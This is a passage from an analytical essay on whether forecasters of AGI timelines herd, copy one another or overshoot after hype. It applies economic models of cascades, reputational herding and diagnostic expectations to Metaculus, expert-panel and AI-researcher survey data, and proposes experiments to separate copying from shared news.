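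To regress errors on revisions, researchers need the outcome and at least two forecasts of it, made by the same person at different times. Steinhardt's project came close because forecasters predicted results on the same benchmarks for four summers in a row, but the published scores compare crowds whose members may have changed.

The expert panel is better placed because it can track how individuals update, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Its organisers have already matched 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026. They rated AI's impact on society on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the question is about 2040, so nobody will know for 14 years whether they moved far enough.

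The panel would need to repeat questions that settle within a year or two, and choose ones where forecasts could be far too high or far too low. FrontierMath no longer meets the second condition, because the score is at 94% and a forecast of 90% can be too low by at most ten points. Tests of judgement, on which AI still does badly, would be more informative, as would questions about robotics or sales, where progress might have other causes.

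A large panel can't make up for a short period. If 300 people answer 50 questions, one round of revisions gives 15,000 observations, but a single unexpectedly good year for AI could push most of the errors the same way. Researchers would have to treat the errors from each period as a group, and would need many periods, including some in which progress was slower than people expected. Metaculus may be the quickest source of data from many periods, because it stores the history of its forecasts and many of its AI questions settle within months.

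## Herding, and why forecasters who move together may not be copying

Forecasters who make the same mistake may have copied one another or relied on the same news, and a chart of their forecasts can't show which.

### How a cascade starts

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer her tip from her choice. It cancels out his own, so he relies on the 51% chance and goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All 100 end up at A, although their tips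 taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose forecasters announce in turn whether AGI will come before or after 2040. They start out thinking the two equally likely, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first forecaster's evidence points to a date before 2040, so she says "before". If the second forecaster's evidence agrees, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

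If the second forecaster also says "before", the third doesn't know whether he tossed a coin, but the two announcements together put the chance of AGI before 2040 at 75%. If her own evidence points to a late date, it lowers the chance only to 57%, so she still says "before". Everyone after her reasons the same way. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, such a group settles on the right answer 75% of the time, barely more than the 70% each forecaster would achieve alone. A large group that pooled its evidence would almost certainly get it right.

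Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small piece of news can break it. If a new public result pointed to a late date and were as informative as one forecaster's private evidence, the next forecaster would start from 57%. If her own evidence also pointed to a late date, she would drop to 36% and say "after".

Real AGI forecasters publish dates or probabilities, which makes a strict cascade unlikely. If the forecasters in the example had published probabilities, the first would have said 70%, and the second, whose evidence agreed, would have said 84%. The third would then say 70% if her evidence pointed to a late date and 93% if it pointed to an early one, so everyone after her could work out what she had seen. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) concludes that cascades usually disappear when people can adjust their choices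 by small amounts.

*On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that herds can form even when choices aren't yes-or-no, as long as the model doesn't make people act in a fixed order. People also turn AGI forecasts into yes-or-no choices, for example when they decide whether to take early dates seriously at all.

### When being wrong alone costs more

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore what they know and copy one another to protect their reputations. In the model, able managers receive useful information and the rest receive only noise, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is able. Because able managers tend to receive the same information, two managers who make the same bad investment may look able but unlucky, while a manager who disagrees with the others looks as if they received noise.

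Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the model, show that managers can have a reason to copy even if their information is independent. A manager looks able when her decision turns out well, and the first manager's decision makes the same choice look more likely to succeed.

Suppose a forecaster privately gives AGI before 2040 a 40% chance, while all her colleagues predict that it will come by then. She gains one reputation point if she is right, loses one if she is wrong along with everyone else, and loses three if she is wrong alone. Her expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if she dissents and 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 if she agrees, so she agrees. If being right alone earned her three points instead of one, her expected score from dissenting would be +0.6, and she would dissent. Concern for reputation can therefore make forecasts either more alike or more different.

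Satopaa (2021) measures the pull towards other forecasters with a number r between 0 and 1. Each forecaster minimises (1 − r) × her expected error + r × her forecast's distance from the others' forecasts. If r is 0.25 and both terms are squared differences in years, a forecaster who privately expects AGI in 2045 will publish 2042 when her colleagues all say 2033.

Unlike people in a cascade, those protecting their reputations don't believe the forecasts they publish, so asking the same people for signed and anonymous forecasts would help to tell the two apart. Reputational herding is probably weaker on Metaculus, where many users go by pseudonyms, than among public commentators.

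### Following people who know more

Suppose a forecaster's own evidence points to 2045 and her colleague's points to 2033. If his evidence is independent of hers and three times as informative, she should give his date three times the weight of her own and move to 2036. Moving all the way to 2033 would be herding, because she would be ignoring her own evidence.

If one forecaster got his date from a report that another has already read, his forecast gives her no new information, and she shouldn't change hers in response. Whether a given move is sensible deference or herding depends on how much evidence the two share, which they may not know.

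### One revision in three parts

A simple equation separates these influences on forecaster i:

rᵢ(t) = b × s(t) + h × [C(t−1) − Fᵢ(t−1)] + eᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is her revision, s(t) is the change that the latest shared news warrants, and b is the share of that change she makes. C(t−1) is the previous consensus, Fᵢ(t−1) is her own previous forecast, and h is the share of the gap between them that she closes. The last term, eᵢ(t), is her response to private information.

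Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2035, 2045 and 2055, and they all see news that warrants a date eight years earlier. The table leaves out private information.

| Forecaster's date before | After the news, without copying (b = 1, h = 0) | After copying, without news (h = 0.2) | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2027 | 2037 | 2029 |
| 2045 | 2037 | 2045 | 2037 |
| 2055 | 2047 | 2053 | 2045 |
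| Average: 2045 | 2037 | 2045 | 2037 |

All three forecasters move their forecasts eight years earlier at once, without copying. Private information would make their revisions less alike, but not by much if the shared news is strong. Suppose that, over many quarters, revisions due to shared news have a standard deviation of four years and revisions due to private information have a standard deviation of two. The correlation between two forecasters' revisions is then 4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8, even though neither has looked at the other's forecast. So a high correlation between revisions is not evidence of herding.

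The pull towards the consensus brings the forecasters closer together but leaves their average at 2045. People who copied only the average could not have brought AGI dates forward by decades. Copying moves the average only if people follow particular forecasters who have already changed their dates.

Suppose a prominent forecaster moves from 2045 to 2033, and every three months everyone else closes a quarter of the remaining gap to his date. Their revisions then match the partial adjustment model exactly, so the consensus alone can't show whether they are following him or reacting slowly to the evidence.

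With individual forecasts, one can remove the effect of shared news by subtracting the group's average revision in each period from each person's own, provided everyone responds equally to that news. In the last column of the table, the forecaster who started at 2035 moved their forecast six years earlier, while the average forecast moved eight years earlier. The two-year difference is the pull towards the consensus.

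But the same news may move forecasters by different numbers of years. Suppose it shortens everyone's expected wait for AGI by 25%, so that waits of 10, 20 and 40 years become 7.5, 15 and 30. The gap between the shortest and the longest shrinks from 30 years to 22.5, and the test would wrongly indicate copying. Measuring revisions as a share of the time remaining would solve the problem in this case.

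Someone who gives an unusually late date for AGI because of a slip or a passing mood will tend to give one closer to other people's forecasts next time, even without looking at them. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, by Allayioti and Garratt, tested whether currency forecasters moved towards the consensus, using forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024. Nearly nine in ten of the tests pointed to herding when they assumed that forecasters could see the current consensus, but fewer than half did when they assumed that forecasters could see only an older one.

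The order in which forecasters move is also useful evidence, but someone who moves after a well-known forecaster may just have read the same news later. A better sign of copying would be if a forecaster followed a leader whose reason for moving didn't apply to her. For example, if he brings his date forward because he has adopted a looser definition of AGI, and she still uses the old one, his change gives her no reason to move her date.

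AGI dates on Metaculus moved sharply earlier in the spring of 2022, and AI researchers' own date then came forward by 13 years between that summer and October 2023. This order doesn't show that the researchers copied Metaculus. They could have been following its forecasters, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in the meantime, and the researchers would have known about both without Metaculus.

### Which side of the forecast the outcome falls on

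*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced a test for herding that doesn't require measuring the news. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's score on a benchmark next year is equally likely to be above or below 40%, and the consensus forecast is 30%. If she publishes 40%, the outcome should fall below 40%, on the consensus side of her forecast, about half the time.

If she herds and publishes 35%, the outcome will fall below her forecast less than half the time, perhaps 40%. If she exaggerates her disagreement and publishes 45%, that will happen perhaps 60% of the time.

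The test statistic, S, is the average of two shares:

S = ½ × [share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high + share of forecasts below the consensus that turn out too low]

An S of 0.5 fits honest forecasts, while a lower value suggests herding and a higher one suggests exaggeration. Averaging the two shares protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. Suppose AI progresses so fast that only 20% of honest forecasts above the consensus turn out too high. If about 80% of those below it turn out too low, S is still 0.5.

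S has to be calculated using a consensus the forecaster could see before she answered. A consensus calculated from the same round of answers contains information she didn't have, so the outcome will tend to fall on the same side of her forecast as that consensus. S would then be above 0.5 even if she were honest.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts do the opposite of herding. Their earnings forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Allayioti and Garratt likewise found values of S above 0.5 for about 77% of currency forecasters. The test can't distinguish forecasters who exaggerate on purpose to stand out from those who believe their forecasts but trust their own information too much.

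Other studies do find evidence of herding among professionals. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new buy or sell recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, which is what would happen if investors expect analysts to herd. *Do financial analysts herd?* reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd in earnings forecasts, where Bernhardt and colleagues found exaggeration. Ferderer and Freedman (2017) inferred herding among forecasters of US economic growth because the forecasters disagreed less while becoming less accurate. The evidence on professional forecasters is too mixed to justify assuming that AGI forecasters herd.

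Like the error test for underreaction, this test requires known outcomes, so researchers would have to use settled milestones rather than AGI itself. Metaculus is a natural place to run it because the site shows its members a consensus, but researchers would need each member's forecasts and when they were made.

They would also need outcomes that fall within the range of the forecasts. If AI companies' revenue exceeds every forecast, none of the forecasts above the consensus is too high and all of those below it are too low, so S is exactly 0.5 whether or not people herded. More than half the forecasts of AI revenue for 2025 were too low, and the test would be almost useless on a question where nearly all of them were.

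The test also needs many questions, however large the crowd. If each question gave one independent result, the test would need about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a true S of 0.4 from 0.5.

### AGI forecasters who read one another

Metaculus makes it easy for its members to copy one another. In early 2025, it showed the community's forecast for the harder AGI question beside the space where members entered their own. The median was 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2026 to 2038. A member with no strong view could enter something similar, which might be sensible, since the site rewards accuracy. But the opinions of the 1,499 people who had forecast by then were not all independent.

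Seeing the median can also make it move more slowly. Suppose new evidence supports 2033 while the page still shows 2045, and each time members update, they enter the midpoint between the two. The median moves to 2039, then 2036, then mid-2034. Each member responds only partly to the news, so b in the equation above is low, even though the cause is the displayed median. Copying of this kind would make a fall in AGI dates more gradual but couldn't start one.

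Particular forecasters could start herding. In December 2026, when the question's estimate stood at April 2030, Metaculus listed several factors that pointed to an earlier date. One was a timelines update posted the month before by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Members who read the update may have learned something new from its analysis, or they may have given the project's dates more weight than the analysis deserved. Metaculus also listed the fact that forecasting can change the forecast.

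The AI Futures Project's forecasters also defer to one another, and sometimes they report it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how long the extra speed (the speed-up factor minus one) takes to double. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo estimated five months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower.

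That choice made a difference of about half a year. In the simplest version of their model, AI makes programmers twice as fast today, and the company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once AI makes them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. The doublings end in May 2028 if each takes five months, or in November 2027 if each takes three and a half.

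Kokotajlo had good reason to defer, since both colleagues study the same question closely and Greenblatt had made a private estimate. Deferring also moved this estimate later, against the general direction of AGI forecasts after 2020. The three authors' median dates for AI that can replace a company's programmers still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. But treating Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts as independent confirmations partly counts Lifland's opinion twice. The same caution applies to forecasters who moved in the same direction in early 2026.

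### Experiments that could isolate copying

The most direct way to measure copying is to control what people see. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes research that randomly varied the information shown to each person forecasting company earnings. A forecasting site could do the same for AGI by hiding the median from a random half of its members. Suppose the median is 2045 when a major new model comes out. If members who can't see the median move to 2037 on average and those who can see it move only to 2040, then seeing the median reduced the average revision by three years.

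This experiment would measure how much the crowd influences members, but some of that influence is justified. It is herding only when members give the crowd more weight than would have made their forecasts most accurate. The site could work out the most accurate weight for each member by running the same experiment on AI questions that settle within months.

The site could also ask members for an answer before showing them the median, let them revise it afterward, and record both. The first answers would show what members think on their own, and the revisions would give a direct estimate of h, the share of the gap to the consensus that members close. No news arrives in the minute between the two answers, so shared news can't explain the change.

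Collecting independent first answers would also improve the forecast. In Banerjee's model, people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices, because everyone after them can then learn more. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some modern courts still do. One reason suggested by their analysis is that if the first speaker is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone may follow at once, and the group's decision then rests on one person's information. A panel of AGI forecasters could likewise hear from its best-known members last.

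Researchers could test whether prominent forecasters influence others by staggering when people see their forecasts. When a prominent forecaster is about to publish a new date, researchers could show it to half of a panel at once and to the other half two weeks later. If both halves move in the first week, they are responding to shared news, but if the second half moves only after seeing the date, they are responding to the forecaster. Researchers could also test whether the supporting argument matters by showing it with the date to some people and showing others the date alone.

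Such a test would work only if the second half didn't hear about the date some other way, which is hard to ensure when the forecaster is well known. Testing Metaculus members on the existing AGI questions would have the same problem, because they have been able to see the median for years and would probably remember it. Researchers would do better to use new questions, such as the chance of AGI before a year that no popular forecast has used, and recruit people who have never forecast AGI.

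## The spread of AGI dates across forecasters

Until someone runs such experiments, the easiest sign of copying to check is how much forecasters' dates differ. Shared news also brings dates closer together, so narrowing is a sign of herding only if it goes further than the evidence can explain.

### How much agreement the evidence can produce

Dispersion is how much forecasters' median dates differ. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2040 and another in 2060, both with bell-shaped forecasts with a standard deviation of 15 years. A new report comes out, and both rightly move 36% of the way towards the date it supports. The gap falls by 36%, from 20 years to 12.8. Both forecasters also become surer of their own dates, with their standard deviations falling from 15 years to 12.

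In this simple model, the gap between the two dates always shrinks by the same proportion as each forecaster's variance, which here falls by 36%, from 225 to 144. If the gap had shrunk by 36% while both forecasters stayed as unsure as before, the report alone could not explain it, but copying might.

Real forecasters can break this rule without copying one another. News that a trend may have changed can make them less sure of their own dates while bringing those dates closer together. Forecasters who do copy others may become more confident, if they mistake agreement for confirmation.

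A stable spread doesn't rule out herding either. Suppose that every quarter, each member of a large group closes 20% of the gap between their date and the consensus, and private information then moves the dates apart by a standard deviation of two years. The spread settles at a standard deviation of about 3.3 years, whereas without the copying it would keep growing.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

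Many published ranges describe a pooled distribution, which averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Its width mixes disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty:

pooled variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the forecasters' mean dates

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2035, 2045 and 2055, and each forecast has a standard deviation of three years. The standard deviation across their dates is 8.2 years, and that of the pooled distribution is 8.7 years. After a surprising year, they expect AGI in 2040, 2045 and 2050, but each forecast now has a standard deviation of 12 years. The spread of their dates has halved to 4.1 years, while the pooled distribution has widened to 12.7 years.

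Murphy and colleagues split the variance in the expert panel's forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. To do this, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's quartiles and combined the curves. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%. Disagreement accounted for 47% on the question about robotaxis' share of American ride-hailing trips, and 59% on the one about AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2030.

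AI Impacts has drawn a 95% confidence band around the average curve from its surveys, and Adamczewski warns that casual readers may mistake it for the range of opinion. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, so it narrows as more people answer. The number of respondents nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, which would by itself have roughly halved the band's width. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

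### Years or proportions

Suppose that in 2020 two forecasters expect AGI in 2050 and 2090, and in 2024 they expect it in 2030 and 2038. The gap between their dates has fallen from 40 years to eight. Their expected waits have fallen from 30 and 70 years to 6 and 14, so the longer wait is still 2.3 times the shorter one. On a logarithmic scale of time remaining, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, the forecasters have not converged. News that cut both waits by 80% would have this effect even if neither forecaster copied the other. If the news instead took five years off everyone's wait, the gap in years would be the better measure.

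The ratio between the two forecasters' waits also changes when neither revises a forecast. If they keep their dates of 2030 and 2038, the longer wait grows from 2.3 times the shorter one in 2024 to three times in 2026. It is safest to calculate the spread both in years and as a ratio, and to distrust a conclusion that depends on which one is used.

### Researchers who had seen the same news

AI researchers still disagreed widely in October 2023, though they had all seen the same striking advances in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Adamczewski's reanalysis includes their raw answers to how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, or 2030 to 2073. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the range was 20 to 200 years.

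Adamczewski also combined the two questions and calculated the probability each researcher gave to full automation by 2048. A quarter gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Some of this spread comes from differences in how the survey asked its questions, but the range of 7 to 50 years comes from people who answered the same question in the same format. A range that wide suggests that these researchers were not closely copying one another.

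On the occupations question, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The question's wording is a likelier cause than herding into two camps. If the researchers belonged to rival camps, we would expect those in the same survey who answered the tasks question to split as sharply, and they did not.

The pooling method can also make forecasters seem to agree more. When AI Impacts averaged the probabilities for the tasks question, the pooled chance rose from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110, a span of 79 years. Adamczewski took the median probability instead and got a span of 55 years, from 2048 to 2103, even though he had added the occupations question, on which researchers disagreed more. If a survey switched methods between rounds, its forecasts could seem to converge even if opinions had not changed.

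Forecasters might also agree because of a shared habit. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the researchers' move to 2047 reflects real progress or an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date, given in 2023, was 24 years away and fits that tendency, but the dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys were 45 and 38 years away. The researchers would therefore have had to acquire the habit in 2023.

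### Metaculus and the expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than the 90th-percentile professional. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panelists forecast whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100.

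| Collected | Forecast | Median date | Quartiles | What the quartiles measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | Disagreement and uncertainty together |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | Disagreement and uncertainty together |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, general AI with robotics | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Disagreement and uncertainty together |
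| April–May 2026 | Panel, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 | A typical expert's own uncertainty |
| April–May 2026 | Panel, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | – | – |

Under the convention that Murphy and colleagues describe, the panel's lower quartile of 2039 is the median of the dates by which each expert gave a 25% chance of AGI. The range from 2039 to 2065 therefore doesn't necessarily contain half of the experts' dates. The published figures could be the same whether every expert gave exactly 2039, 2050 and 2065 or the experts disagreed by decades, so the quartiles can't show whether the experts herded.

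The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI widened from about four years in January 2025 to more than five in June 2026. The increase looks much larger as a ratio, with the later quartile going from about seven times as far away as the earlier one to about 14 times. But the earlier quartile was only five months away in June 2026, and if it had been two months later, the ratio would have been 10 instead of 14.

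On the harder question, by contrast, the middle half of the forecast distribution spanned about 12 years in both early 2025 and June 2026, though it narrowed somewhat as a proportion of the time remaining. Neither question shows the marked narrowing in years that one would expect if forecasters had recently begun herding, but changes in their individual uncertainty could be hiding the effect.

### One herd, several herds or different questions

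The experts' date was 17 years later than the Metaculus date for the harder question. The real gap is probably larger, because the experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, while Metaculus forecasters can include the possibility that it comes much later. Multiplying the experts' quartile probabilities by the 80% chance they gave that assumption yields roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts their overall 50% date around 2057, some 24 years after Metaculus's.

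Forecasts this far apart seem to fit separate herds better than a single one, since the experts and superforecasters on the panel gave dates only three years apart. But they were answering the same question with the same background information, which could have made their answers similar without any copying.

The definitions also differ. Metaculus requires robotics, which should make its date later than the panel's. But the panel requires AI to beat most professionals in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost, and a majority of panelists to agree that it has. Those requirements should make the panel's date later. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, so differences in wording could easily account for a gap of 17 or 24 years.

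The 2022 persuasion tournament allows a fairer comparison. Its "advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Unlike the system in the harder Metaculus question, it did not have to assemble a model car, so it should have been easier to build. A stricter definition therefore can't explain why, when the tournament closed, the superforecasters' date was 20 years later than the Metaculus date and the experts' was six years later.

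The superforecasters almost certainly knew about the Metaculus forecast. Several of the tournament team summaries that Hadshar quotes mention it, and one suggests deferring somewhat to Metaculus, Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil unless there are strong arguments against them. Some participants may have deferred, but the superforecasters as a group did not do so enough to close the gap.

### Four months of argument

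The tournament tested how much people influence one another when they have good reason to listen. Participants exchanged arguments for four months, and the organisers rewarded them for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants, with the largest disagreement about the risks from AI. The published version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. These results are about the chance of a catastrophe, so they don't show whether participants' AGI dates came closer together. But they make it harder to believe that forecasters adopt one another's views about AI merely because they have read them.

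The lack of convergence is also hard to explain by rational learning. Karger and colleagues note that it would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence by the rules of probability. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this explanation with their finding that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

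The same people overestimated other participants' long-term forecasts of AI risk. This suggests that herding could happen inside a group that outsiders can't persuade, because members may defer to a consensus they imagine to be more extreme than it is.

A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, this gap doesn't show how far apart forecasters usually are.

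### Following the same people

The spread of forecasts can shrink because some forecasters stop answering, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090. If the last two stop answering, the range falls from 60 years to 10.

Some forecasting methods are designed to bring forecasts together. One is the Delphi exercise, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a common way to forecast AI. Participants answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. They may end up agreeing because the arguments were good or because they moved towards the middle of the group, so researchers should measure dispersion in the first round.

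Even in a stable group, forecasts can converge for more than one reason. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who had the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's team, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They had all seen METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. But METR considered any speed-up from 1.3 to three times plausible, which left plenty of room for disagreement, so working together may also have helped align their forecasts.

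The best evidence comes from the expert panel, which asked the same people twice how much AI would affect society by 2040. The superforecasters' average was 0.36 points below the experts' in summer 2025 but only 0.17 below in spring 2026. Among the experts, the share who thought AI would most likely be a technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%. The public's average hardly moved, so it fell further behind the experts'.

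Superforecasters may have copied the experts, or both groups may have followed the news about AI more closely than the public did. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points, away from where the superforecasters had been, so mutual copying can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. If news raised both averages by 0.3 points and each group then moved 0.1 points towards the other, the experts' average would rise by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4, almost exactly the rises observed. The same figures would result if neither group copied the other and the superforecasters found the news more surprising than the experts did.

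## Hype: overshoot followed by reversal

Forecasters can agree on a date for AGI, with or without copying one another, and all be too early. If excitement made their forecasts too early, those forecasts should eventually move back toward later dates.

### How forecasters exaggerate real news

Hype can be an overreaction to real news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, trace this overreaction to what psychologists call representativeness, the tendency to overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is distinctive of that group. For example, about 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide. Someone picturing an Irish crowd therefore imagines too many redheads, even though five times as many Irish people have dark brown hair.

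In their model, forecasters likewise give too much weight to whatever the latest news has made more likely. After an impressive new AI model comes out, the chance of early AGI has risen more than the chance of late AGI, so early AGI comes to mind first and forecasters overrate it. The model reduces to a short formula:

F(t) = B(t) + h[B(t) − B(t−1)]

As before, F(t) is the forecast people make and B(t) is the forecast the evidence warrants. The parameter h is the overshoot as a share of the latest news, and it is 0 for a rational forecaster.

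Suppose news moves the warranted date from 2060 to 2048. If h is 0.5, forecasters overshoot by six years and say 2042, which is 18 years earlier than their previous forecast. If no news arrives in the next period, B stays the same, the second term is zero, and forecasters push their date back six years to 2048, even though AI has had no setback.

When unpredictable news n(t) arrives every period, the revisions are:

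r(t) = (1 + h) n(t) − h n(t−1)

Each revision undoes the previous overshoot, so the correlation between neighbouring revisions is −h(1 + h) / [(1 + h)² + h²], or −0.3 when h is 0.5. Regressing forecast errors on revisions also gives a slope of −0.3, which means that for every ten years forecasters move their date earlier, AGI will on average arrive three years later than the new date. For sluggish forecasters, the correlation and the slope would both be positive.

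Bordalo and colleagues looked for this pattern in forecasts of the credit spread, which is how much more interest companies pay than the US government. About 40 financial institutions made these forecasts every quarter from 1999 to 2014. When the current spread was one percentage point higher, their average forecast for the following year was 0.65 points higher, but the actual spread was only 0.39 points higher. The forecasters were too optimistic when spreads were low, as in 2005 to 2008, and too pessimistic when spreads were high. They also tended to raise their forecasts after periods of low spreads, so their revisions were predictable.

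From these errors, Bordalo and colleagues calculated an h of 0.91. If AGI forecasters overshot by as much, news worth 12 years would move their date almost 23 years earlier, and they would later reverse about 11 of those years. But the estimate is rough, because the 64 quarters contain only a few booms and busts, and Bordalo and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a strict test of rationality. In the simulations of interest-rate forecasts described earlier, rational forecasters who started out believing that changes last longer than they do also made errors of this kind.

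An overshoot distorts small probabilities more than it distorts the date. A bell-shaped forecast centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years gives a 2.3% chance that AGI will come after 2070. If excitement shifts the whole forecast ten years earlier, that chance falls to 0.13%, about a seventeenth of what it was. Someone whose date is only moderately too early may therefore be far too confident that AGI won't arrive late.

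### Mistaking a run of good years for a trend

In the formula, forecasters correct their mistake in the next period, but excitement can build for much longer if people extrapolate from a run of good news. In *A model of investor sentiment*, Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998) imagine an investor following a company whose profits are a random walk, so a rise this year doesn't help predict whether they will rise next year. The investor believes that profits go through some phases in which a rise tends to reverse and others in which it tends to continue. After one good announcement he expects a reversal, so he underreacts. After several in a row he decides that the company is in a growth phase, and he pays too much for its shares.

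The investor updates his beliefs by the rules of probability, and his only mistake is his assumption about how profits behave. He reasons like the forecaster in the earlier example, who saw four fast years of AI progress and moved her mean date from 2054 to 2038. She was right to do so if fast progress comes in lasting phases. But if one fast year doesn't help predict the next, her date should have stayed close to 2054, and most of her 16-year revision was an overshoot. Whether her forecasts show learning or hype therefore depends on whether fast progress persists, which she could not observe.

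She would also be slow to correct the overshoot. A fast year doubles her odds that progress will last, and a slow year cuts them to a third. After one fast year and one slow year, her probability would fall only from 80% to 73%, and her forecast date would become only two years later.

Share prices show both of the investor's errors. Barberis and colleagues report that in the 60 trading days after companies announced their earnings, the shares with the best surprises returned 4.2% more than those with the worst, so prices had moved too little at first. Over three to five years, returns reverse, and shares that had done extremely badly over the previous five years beat those that had done extremely well.

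Some economists think the long-run pattern is a reward for risk, because the shares that did badly may be riskier to hold. But in one study that Barberis and colleagues cite, the companies with the highest growth forecasts from stock analysts later had much lower returns than those with the lowest, and their shares tended to fall when they announced their earnings. This suggests that analysts and investors had expected too much. If AGI forecasters correct themselves as slowly as these investors, there has been time since 2020 for only one or two cycles of overshoot and reversal.

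### Too slow at first, then too far

Forecasters can underreact to an event at first and overreact to it later. In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) studied professional forecasts of US unemployment and inflation from 1968 to 2017. After the kind of shock that causes most recessions, unemployment peaked about three quarters later and returned to normal within three years. The average forecast was too low for roughly the first year and then too high, because forecasters expected unemployment to stay up longer than it did. For inflation, the errors changed sign after about a year and a half.

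Angeletos and colleagues explain this with two assumptions. Each forecaster sees only a noisy version of the news, so the average forecast moves slowly. Forecasters also overestimate how long shocks last, so they overshoot once they have caught up. The evidence is stronger for unemployment than for inflation, where the overshoot nearly disappeared with a different method of identifying the shocks.

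A regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions mixes the slow early response with the later overshoot, and the sign of the slope depends on which gets more weight. The positive slopes that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found therefore don't rule out a later overshoot. Their estimate that errors halve within six months to a year doesn't rule one out either, because, as Angeletos and colleagues point out, their method forced the errors to keep the same sign and so could not have detected an overshoot.

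Different people may also be making the two errors, overreaction and underreaction. In *The Dynamics of Disagreement*, Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2022) studied shares that had risen or fallen sharply and that investors could not easily bet against. They inferred that one group of investors overreacts to news and stays biased for about five years, while another underreacts and takes about a year to catch up. If AGI forecasters divide in the same way, their median forecast could be close to the date the evidence warrants even if few individual forecasts are.

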